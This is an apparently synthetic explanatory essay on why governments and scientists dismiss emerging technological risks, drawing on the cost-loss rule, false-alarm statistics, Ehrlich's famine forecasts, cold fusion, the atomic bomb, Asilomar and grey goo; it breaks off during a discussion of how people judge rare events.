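# Why political institutions dismiss emerging technological risks as science fiction, and how to correct the bias

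## What it means to dismiss a risk wrongly

An emerging technological risk is a possible large harm from a technology that is new or not yet built, with little or no record of past harm. The atomic bomb was one in 1939, and an engineered pandemic virus is one now. Governments usually hear about such risks from specialists, as predictions about things that legislators have often seen only in films. Some predictions that deserve attention never get it, but ignoring those that deserve very little saves money and sometimes lives. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart in advance.

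Dismissal means setting a risk aside without weighing the evidence for it. It takes three forms. The first is ridicule. The philosopher Huw Price gives an example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). On the eve of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch in 1986, engineers feared that cold would ruin the seals in the booster rockets, and a NASA manager responded by asking whether they wanted him to wait until April. The second is indefinite postponement, which accepts that the danger may one day be real but sets no date for examining it. In 2023, for example, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The third is omission from procedure. A planning office that scores hazards by how often they have occurred has no score for one that has never occurred, so it leaves that hazard off the list. Omission is the hardest form to notice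 because it can happen without anyone saying anything foolish.

An official who reads the engineers' report, puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and explains why has disagreed with the engineers, not dismissed them, even if the official turns out to be wrong, because other people can check the reasons. Price takes no side on whether AI threatens humanity. He objects that *Nature*'s editors called the warnings fearmongering, and suggested that they suited technology companies, without assembling expertise to match that of the scientists who gave them. A warner's motives can affect how far to trust the warning, but they don't show how likely the disaster is. Since money and attention are finite, it can also be reasonable to postpone a question, with a plan to reopen it on a set date or when a specified trigger occurs.

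### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth acting on. In the example that Palmer and Richardson give in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss that bad weather would cause, so the user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent. Many precautions only reduce a danger, so the general form needs one more term. A precaution pays if

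probability of the harm × share of it the precaution prevents × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

If a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $500 million a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the same precaution is worth at most $500,000 a year. If the precaution costs $50 million a year, it breaks even at a chance of 1 in 10,000.

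Two people can therefore agree on the damage and on how well the precaution works, but still differ a thousandfold on what to spend because they disagree about the probability. Estimates at NASA differed by that much. Its managers told the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, they put it at about 1 in 100. This is why disputes over a speculative risk so often come down to its probability, which is also the hardest number to estimate for a new technology. Price answers that the difficulty is one of degree. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

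Price argues that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The cost-loss rule gives the same result, since a loss ten times larger justifies the same precaution at a tenth of the probability. Applied without limit, however, this principle would let anyone justify any precaution by inventing a big enough catastrophe, an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection when the alarm comes from people without expertise, but it helps less when qualified people disagree, as Price grants they do about AI, because officials still have to decide whose probability estimate to use.

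### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real danger that a government ignored. A false alarm is a warning that it acted on when there was no danger. The two better outcomes are acting on a true warning and ignoring a false one.

Institutions choose which kind of error to make more often, whether or not they admit it. Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Neither could adopt the other's standard without disaster, and neither can eliminate both kinds of error.

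Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, quantifies the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. He considers a hazard such as a freezing day, which comes one day in thirty and costs ten times as much to suffer as to guard against. He holds the forecaster's skill fixed and varies only how readily the forecaster warns. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster warns on about 8 percent of the harmless days. At that threshold, his formula implies that the forecaster catches a little under half of the freezes. To catch three quarters of them, the forecaster has to warn on about 23 percent of the harmless days. Reducing both missed freezes and false alarms requires a better forecast.

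Stephenson's analysis of very rare events gives sceptics some support. As the event becomes rarer, false alarms come to account for most of the average cost, and a warning system beats doing nothing only if it warns far less often than the event occurs. But this assumes that the precaution keeps costing an appreciable fraction of the loss. If the possible loss grows as fast as its probability shrinks, as people who warn of catastrophe usually claim, much of the warning system's disadvantage disappears. An average is also a poor guide for anyone who could not survive the worst case. In Stephenson's example, the 23 percent setting is wasteful on average but best limits the cost of an unusually bad month.

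False alarms do harm, and sometimes they cause deaths. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population, and the programme reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

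Ford's 1976 swine flu vaccination programme responded to a false alarm, but the decision to start it may still have been a good one. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the chance of a repeat was above about 3.5 percent, a fully effective programme was worth its $135 million cost, leaving out the harm the vaccine did. Ford's advisers also believed that a major epidemic had followed every new strain. If the officials made a mistake, it was probably in how they treated the options between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign came, but the minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

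### The warnings that nobody remembers

Suppose that experts issue 1,000 warnings, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and that a government dismisses every one. About ten come true. Those ten get inquiries, books and anniversaries, and the other 990 get nothing. Anyone who learns the history from the books will conclude that governments which ignore warnings always regret it. (The arithmetic doesn't acquit the government either. If each of the ten cost $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance was ample reason to act.)

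This selection problem affects even careful work. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies on early warnings, covering hazards such as lead in petrol, mercury and DDT. Most of the cases, including all of those in the first volume, are misses. According to Hansen and Tickner, the first volume's editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. *Late lessons from early warnings* plainly takes the view that regulators often get things wrong, Maynard remarked in a review, but "we have no way of knowing how often they 'get things right'".

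To try to fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases for the second volume that critics had described as false alarms. They counted only those in which a government had taken regulatory action and later science gave high confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. Four cases met both criteria: the swine flu campaign, warning labels on saccharin, extra maize planting against a blight that did not return, and American reluctance to allow food irradiation. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed risks. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study label highly uncertain risks as "real".

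Cox has a point. Four in 88 is also not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because nobody knows how many precautions the 88 came from. The definition also excludes every alarm that regulators never acted on, including the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Those are the valuable cases for anyone studying dismissal. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, for example, and were right to do so, since large studies found no link.

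### The famines forecast around 1970

Sceptics think that people instead forget the false alarms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis lists supposedly imminent catastrophes that never arrived and says that most "have been discreetly forgotten". His main examples come from the decade around 1970.

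The most famous false alarm is *The Population Bomb*, which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published in 1968. It said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famine killed four to five million people in that decade, mostly because of war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. The world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The share of people in developing countries who were undernourished dropped from 37 percent to 8.2 percent. Ehrlich later protested that he had offered scenarios rather than predictions. The book does contain that caveat, but in 1970 he told CBS News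 that "the end" would come within fifteen years.

Other books also predicted disaster. *Famine 1975!* had appeared the year before his, and *The Limits to Growth*, which projected economic collapse as resources ran out, followed in 1972. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook attributes the failed predictions to what he calls the Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend, the habit of assuming that today's trend will continue unchanged into the distant future. Instead, farmers used better seeds, more fertiliser and drip irrigation, and birth rates fell.

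Governments took these warnings seriously. A commission chartered by President Carter repeated most of them in 1980, according to Reason's *Missing Link in the Resource Equation*, and some governments had already gone much further. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and Smithsonian magazine reports more than eight million sterilisations in a single year of the mid-1970s. Ehrlich's book did not cause all of this, and Ehrlich, who favoured sterilisation programmes, denied responsibility for their brutality. After he died in 2026, a leading scientific journal called him a "visionary", and *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) attacked the tribute for not mentioning coercion.

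The economist Julian Simon built a general argument from this record. In *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980), he argued that false bad news circulates widely despite contrary evidence, and that farmland was increasing and resources were becoming less scarce. That year he bet Ehrlich that the real price of five metals would fall over the next decade. Ehrlich lost and posted him a cheque for $576.07. The bet is often retold as a lesson, but it proves less than people think. In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski ran the same wager on prices from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won in 61.2 percent of ten-year periods. Even HumanProgress, which takes Simon's side, quotes that figure. The failed famine forecast is much better evidence for the sceptics than the metals bet.

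The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a forecast that extends a trend and assumes that nobody will respond to it. It does not justify Lewis's certainty about AI. He calls the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "nonsense" and says the question is not whether the people warning of it are right, "since they are not". But his own list of false prophecies includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. The forecaster greatly overestimated the deaths, which Lewis puts at 7 million for Covid-19, but was right that a pandemic would come. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war could destroy whole societies, although no such war has ever taken place, so he evidently doesn't need a precedent to take a danger seriously. And no list of past predictions can include a correct forecast of human extinction, whatever the true odds, because nobody would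 be left to compile it.

### Changing the risk and keeping the evidence

One way to separate bias from sound scepticism is to ask whether the same evidence would have prompted action if the risk had been familiar. If several independent engineers calculated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a large dam would collapse, most governments would at least send inspectors, even if no dam of that design had ever failed. If governments only joke about evidence of the same quality for a new technology, they are dismissing the risk because it is strange, without an argument against it. If the evidence would not have been enough to get the dam inspected either, leaving the matter alone is sound. The comparison has to be fair, because familiar dangers usually come with a count of past disasters, which is real evidence that a new technology lacks.

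Ehrlich's forecast does badly on this test. Famine was a familiar danger in 1968, and the historian Cormac Ó Gráda lists six famines in the fifty years before the book (Econlib, 2014). Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls the warning "at least plausible at the time". It was not certain, though, and anyone who asked how farmers might respond to falling food supplies had good grounds to doubt him. People who laughed at the forecast without considering such questions were right only by luck.

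The swine flu affair shows that a government can act on little evidence when a danger is well known. President Ford tried to have 200 million people vaccinated on the evidence of twelve sick soldiers and a pattern in past epidemics. People who warn about a technology that has not yet hurt anyone can rarely expect to be taken as seriously, though Ford perhaps should have asked for more evidence.

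## How experts rule a risk out of serious discussion

President Ford could not judge a strain of influenza himself, and he acted in 1976 because prominent virologists told him to. Most officials likewise rely on scientists to tell them which risks from a new technology are plausible, so a warning that scientists find absurd seldom reaches a budget meeting.

### How scientists draw the line

Philosophers have long argued about what separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) pointed out that other people make this distinction every day. The National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. When scientists make the distinction in public, by picking out certain features of science, such as its methods or values, and using them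 to mark another activity as non-science, Gieryn called it boundary-work.

The features of science that scientists emphasize depend on the rival they face. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall competed with the clergy for authority and with engineers for money. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and too noble to need a practical use when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is all of these things.

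Scientists use boundary-work to take over territory from another profession, to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for what people do with research, and to expel rivals who call themselves scientists. The last use matters most for an unwelcome warning. Gieryn's example is phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. Until about 1820, the public regarded its leading advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, as a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists objected that he put a religious mission ahead of the search for knowledge, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to public opinion instead of to experts. The anatomists prevailed, with Edinburgh University refusing Combe its chair of logic and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refusing to let him form a phrenological section.

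Combe was wrong about skulls, and some of his critics had tested his claims. The philosopher William Hamilton checked his claim that the cerebellum, which Combe thought controlled sexual activity, was larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe retreated to saying that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that anatomists could not judge it fairly, since most had already expressed contempt for it. Hamilton's measurements were evidence against phrenology, but his challenge was much weaker because it would have worked just as well against a true theory with a bad reputation.

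Boundary-work therefore explains how scientists exclude a subject, but not whether they were right to. It affects government because, as Gieryn notes, courts and government hearings call on scientists for reliable facts on which to base decisions. Officials sometimes choose other experts. Tyndall, for example, advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses for sixteen years and resigned in protest after it preferred its engineers' advice.

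### The reputation trap

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes how a subject can stay excluded from serious discussion. After a claim fails in public and becomes a byword for bad science, taking an interest in it looks like poor judgement. Most scientists stay away to protect their reputations. The few who carry on are already disreputable, so hardly anyone outside the field reads their results, good or bad. Everyone else then takes the lack of respectable research as a sign that there is nothing to find.

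Price calls this a reputation trap, and his main example is cold fusion. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a table top. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed. Physicists and chemists from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, so effectively that their colleague David Goodstein thought the matter was over. A year after the announcement, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Farewell (not fond) to cold fusion".

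Price objects to how scientists treated later evidence for cold fusion, not to their doubts in 1989. A failed replication is only provisional evidence against a claim, so careful new results ought to have interested the people who had relied on the old failures. He argues that scientists instead ignored the new results because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and that they considered it pseudoscience because the early replications had failed. Words such as "crank" and "debunked" help sustain this circular reasoning, since anyone can use them without understanding the physics.

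The trap also lowers the quality of research in the dismissed field. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes Goodstein's 1994 description of cold fusion as "a pariah field, cast out by the scientific establishment". Refereed journals almost never accepted its papers, so the papers missed the criticism that referees provide. The researchers felt besieged and avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies, and crackpots flourished. An outsider who looked would find plenty of bad work and could reasonably conclude that the field deserved its reputation.

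Government forecasters can have the same problem. Price met technology forecasters at a large national organisation who could not persuade it to list cold fusion as a development of possible strategic interest, even with a low probability. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that people who had tried cold fusion research considered it "a career ender". Officials who worked on asteroid impacts met a milder version of this, which they called the giggle factor. Price thinks warnings of catastrophe can be dismissed in the same way. In 2017 he helped to organise a workshop that brought together researchers on AI and nanotechnology risk and one from cold fusion.

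### Did cold fusion deserve it?

Most physicists would say that cold fusion deserved its bad reputation. Fleischmann and Pons went to the press before other scientists could examine their work. Nathan Lewis, a critic at Caltech, objected that local hot spots could have distorted their heat measurements, that the apparatus might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that they had run too few control experiments. One group used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and saw no sign of fusion.

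Price's record of judging the evidence also supports the sceptics' case. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, and thought the field would soon be mainstream. Rossi's American backer refused to pay an $89 million success fee, and by 2019 Price had conceded that there was evidence of dishonesty. Price had also bet several critics that Rossi or a second inventor would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019, and he lost. He and his co-authors on *Gatekeeping* say openly that they are advocates, and some of them work in the field.

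Price replies that critics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. In 2016 *New Scientist* wrote that there was "no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work". Price compares this to a captain who sees no compelling reason to expect icebergs and keeps sailing at full speed. Cold fusion is a possible benefit rather than a danger, but the same reasoning applies, because a world short of clean energy loses a great deal by overlooking a source of it. He suggested that a 5 percent chance of cold fusion working would be ample reason to investigate it.

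Price could have asked for far less. If a new source of clean energy were worth $1 trillion, a $10 million search would pay for itself on average with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. But people could claim similar odds for many strange ideas about energy, and funders can't investigate them all. Reputation is a quick way to shorten the list. Price accepts that this filter usually works well, and he admits he isn't sure how to relax it in special cases without letting in too many other ideas.

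Google eventually funded research into cold fusion, spending about $10 million from 2015. In 2019 its researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effects that supporters claimed, but that nobody had yet properly tested the conditions in which they were supposed to occur. In February 2023 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for speculative research, put another $10 million into eight projects to "break the stalemate", according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). Texas Tech University received $1.15 million for one of the projects, partly to provide the other teams with advanced detection of nuclear products (ARPA-E, 2025).

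In August 2025 a Canadian group that had taken part in Google's programme published a positive result, though a much more modest one than the 1989 claim. The group fired deuterium ions at a palladium target. Using an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by an average of 15 percent, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because physicists have known since 1934 that bombarding such targets causes fusion, and the group detected neutrons but did not measure heat. The device produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it takes in, Nature Asia reports, and Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) calls it unlikely to become a source of energy.

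Scientists were probably right to reject the original cold fusion claim, but they were still wrong to discourage people so strongly from testing it. Google's null result gives a sceptic better evidence than decades of avoiding the subject, because the people who reported it had done the experiments and had some reason to hope for a different answer. The US government could have had similar evidence much sooner. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the field. About a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring, and nearly all said that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals. Researchers in the field complain that they never received the funding.

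### Atomic energy, 1933 to 1942

Price's favourite example of an expert who closed a question too early is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Price, following Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), says that Szilard had thought of the principle of the chain reaction by the next day. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each generation of reactions would be larger than the last.

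Rutherford had a reason for dismissing atomic energy, though people usually tell the story as one about arrogance. Physicists at the time broke up nuclei by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that, but he missed the possibility that a reaction might keep itself going. The historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford had privately advised a senior defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

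Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934, and within a few months he had added the possibility of an explosion. He wanted the British government to keep the patent secret, but the War Office told him in October 1935 that it saw no reason to. He then approached the Admiralty through the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, who in effect applied the cost-loss rule. Lindemann advised that secrecy was worth having even if the odds were a hundred to one against, because it would cost the government nothing. The Admiralty took the patent in 1936.

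Szilard still didn't know which element would work. His experiments went so badly that in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. Weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

By then Szilard was in the United States, where he recruited a more famous messenger, Albert Einstein. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt received it in October and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard later recalled that an army officer told its first meeting that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that, if so, perhaps the Army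 could manage with a smaller budget. The committee backed a grant of $6,000, mainly for graphite, which the Army and Navy provided in February 1940. The physicists had asked for that amount, so its small size doesn't show that the committee dismissed them. Spending then grew slowly. Henry Smyth's official 1945 account of the project puts the research contracts approved by November 1941 at about $300,000.

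British officials began with at least as much doubt. Henry Tizard, who led the government's scientific work on air defence, reportedly put the odds against a uranium weapon at 100,000 to 1. A calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, changed officials' minds. The two had time to work on uranium partly because the authorities would not let enemy aliens work on radar. Earlier estimates had suggested that a bomb would need tons of uranium, but in March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

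The British government formed a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to study whether a uranium bomb was possible. Its members wrote that they had started "with more scepticism than belief" but felt that somebody had to investigate. In July 1941 they reported that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They expected a plant to cost about £5 million and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

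Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe. When the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant flew to America in August 1941 to find out why nobody had answered, he learned that Briggs had not shown them to his committee. Oliphant then lobbied leading American physicists directly. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran the country's wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings, and the president approved a much larger effort. Roosevelt agreed to full-scale construction in June 1942, and that December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

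### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s warned of the risks themselves. At a conference in June 1973, they heard that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer could join DNA from different sources and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* published their letter that September.

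The Academy asked Paul Berg of Stanford University to form a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose method was at issue, and James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and a sceptical official could have used almost the same words to justify doing nothing.

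The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, set up an advisory committee in October 1974. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, with weakened bacteria and sealed rooms for the riskier experiments. The NIH issued binding guidelines for the research it funded on 23 June 1976, less than three years after Singer and Söll's letter.

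The feared epidemics never came. Experiments published in 1979 found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in stages that year. Watson came to regard the whole affair as a mistake. Asilomar looks largely like a false alarm about the hazards scientists raised there. But the delay of a year or two to some experiments was a small loss, and people had very little evidence about the risk when they chose to wait.

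Asilomar was also boundary-work, of the kind that protects scientists' independence. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Sheldon Krimsky criticised this narrow definition of the problem in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). By regulating themselves first, the biologists also helped to keep others from regulating them. Congress considered several bills on gene splicing in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Officials were quick to listen to these scientists, but also let them decide which risks to discuss.

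### Grey goo, 1986 to 2004

Eric Drexler was a young engineer associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He proposed machines the size of molecules, called assemblers, that would build things by placing atoms or small groups of atoms where they were wanted. An assembler could also copy itself. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. The population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. If the machines never ran out of material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. He used the term "gray goo" for the danger that such machines might escape and consume living things.

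The "if" in that calculation is important. Some common bacteria double almost as fast in good conditions, about every 20 minutes, but they have not consumed the planet because they run out of food and energy and other organisms eat them. A machine that did better would have to get its energy and raw materials from the open environment while competing with organisms that have been evolving to do the same for billions of years.

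Most chemists took little interest in Drexler's idea of assemblers for more than a decade, until governments began to spend heavily on a different kind of nanotechnology, mostly new materials and very fine particles. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had urged Congress to fund that work, and he became Drexler's main opponent. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but there would be no room for them, and they would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that molecular machines in living cells, such as the ribosomes that build proteins, work without them.

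*Chemical & Engineering News* printed a longer exchange between the two in December 2003. Smalley now made a better argument, that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only certain kinds of material, so they don't show that a machine could build almost anything in a vacuum. Drexler answered that his machines would guide reactive molecules into position mechanically, and objected that Smalley was still attacking a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he and the people around him "have scared our children". That complaint about the warning's effect has no bearing on whether assemblers can work.

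In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report commissioned by the British government. Their working group had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature for self-replicating machines of this kind, and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. It focused instead on nanoparticles, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known about their effects.

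Nobody has built a grey goo machine, so dismissing the danger has looked right so far, but some of the reasons people gave were better than others. A lack of peer-reviewed papers is weak evidence when chemists have reason to avoid a subject, and by relying on it the working group came close to the circular reasoning that Price describes. The lack of interest from industry was a stronger reason. If nobody knows how to build such a machine and nobody is trying to, an accident with one is not imminent, and a government can safely turn to particles that factories already make. Smalley's argument about fingers was against something Drexler had not suggested.

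Some of the most careful work on the danger came from people who believed assemblers could be built. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that a swarm of replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need some 20 months to consume the living world, and that a faster swarm would give off more heat and be easier to detect. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that the factories they had in mind did not need machines that could replicate in the wild, so nobody would build such a machine by accident, though someone might on purpose. Both analyses rest on many assumptions, but they address the danger itself, which most of the public argument did not.

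Congress also handled the question better than one would expect from the public argument. In a 2003 law that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, it asked the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The council's panel reported in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that nobody could yet reliably predict how well Drexler's proposed systems would perform, and it recommended experiments to find out. This was a good answer, though it came twenty years after Drexler's book.

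### How much the messenger matters

When the leading researchers in a field warned about their own work, officials acted within three years. Szilard, a refugee with a patent, waited until 1941 for officials to act, and Drexler, an outsider with a popular book, mostly met with silence and then scorn. Governments may therefore appear to respond to reputation rather than evidence.

The US government took about as long to act on uranium as on recombinant DNA, so the dates are weaker evidence of a difference than they seem. Before 1939 nobody, including Szilard, knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, so there was little for a government to fund beyond a search. Roosevelt's decision came about 33 months after Szilard heard about the splitting of uranium in January 1939, and the NIH guidelines came about 33 months after Singer and Söll's letter. The delay over uranium was more dangerous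 because a war had started and Germany had a programme too, though it never came near a bomb.

Reputation helped scientists reach officials. Einstein's signature got Szilard's warning to the president, and Oliphant needed eminent Americans to get past Briggs. But Einstein's support brought only $6,000 at first, whereas Frisch and Peierls, then classed as enemy aliens, persuaded the British government to act with a few pages of physics. They had given officials a quantity that other physicists could check. Drexler's book, by contrast, gave an alarming growth rate but no way to build the first machine.

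Berg's group had other advantages besides fame. Its members were asking for restrictions on their own research, so nobody could easily accuse them of seeking money or attention. They could also stop the experiments themselves while the NIH decided what to do, and the technique that worried them already existed. Any of these might explain the quick response, and three cases are too few to separate their effects. Eminent scientists also tend to know more about their subject, so an official who listens to them first isn't necessarily biased.

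The cases are also unusual because they are famous. A fair test of how much reputation matters would need eminent people whose warnings governments ignored, obscure people whose warnings they took up, and a record of which warnings came true. In these three cases, reputation was also a poor guide to who was right. The refugees were right about the bomb, the celebrated biologists were mostly wrong about escaped bacteria, and the Nobel laureate who ridiculed grey goo has been right so far, though partly for bad reasons.

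## Why politicians and voters give little weight to disasters they have not seen

A minister who believes a warning from respected scientists still has to weigh the risk against hospital waiting lists and an election in two years. The minister will usually be inclined to put off dealing with the danger, because the disaster has not happened in their lifetime and voters seldom thank anyone for preventing one.

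### Forty quiet years

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appeared more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because words that start with K are easier to think of than words like "ask". The shortcut usually works because common things are easy to remember, but it fails for disasters that nobody remembers.

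A vivid example can change how much weight people give to a known risk, as it did with California's levees. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. They included many voters in Los Angeles, whom most of the work would not protect. Katrina was evidence as well as a memorable story, because it showed how much damage a levee failure could do. But California's levees were no weaker than before, and experts had already known about the danger.

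Vivid examples can also lead governments to spend too much. Healy and Malhotra suggest that American airline security after the September 11 attacks may be a case of this.

An official's own career is a poor guide to rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an official who spends five years in a post has a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) of never seeing it. Over a 40-year career, that chance is still 67 percent (0.99⁴⁰), so most officials would retire believing they had been right not to worry.

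Forty years without a disaster is strong evidence only against dangers that are fairly common. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of going 40 years without it is only about 1.5 percent. The same record is much less useful for telling a yearly chance of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. An official who first thought those two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 41 percent chance after 40 years without the event. Under the cost-loss rule, the higher rate justifies ten times as much spending. A new technology has a record shorter than 40 years, and its danger may grow as it improves.

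*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment on how people choose when they have to learn the odds for themselves. The researchers gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read a description of the odds. The other half could sample the payoffs of each gamble as often as they liked, by pressing one of two buttons on a screen, before choosing one to play for money. Each of the six pairs went to 25 students in each group.

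One of the choices resembled buying insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was accepted by 64 percent of those who read the odds but only 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

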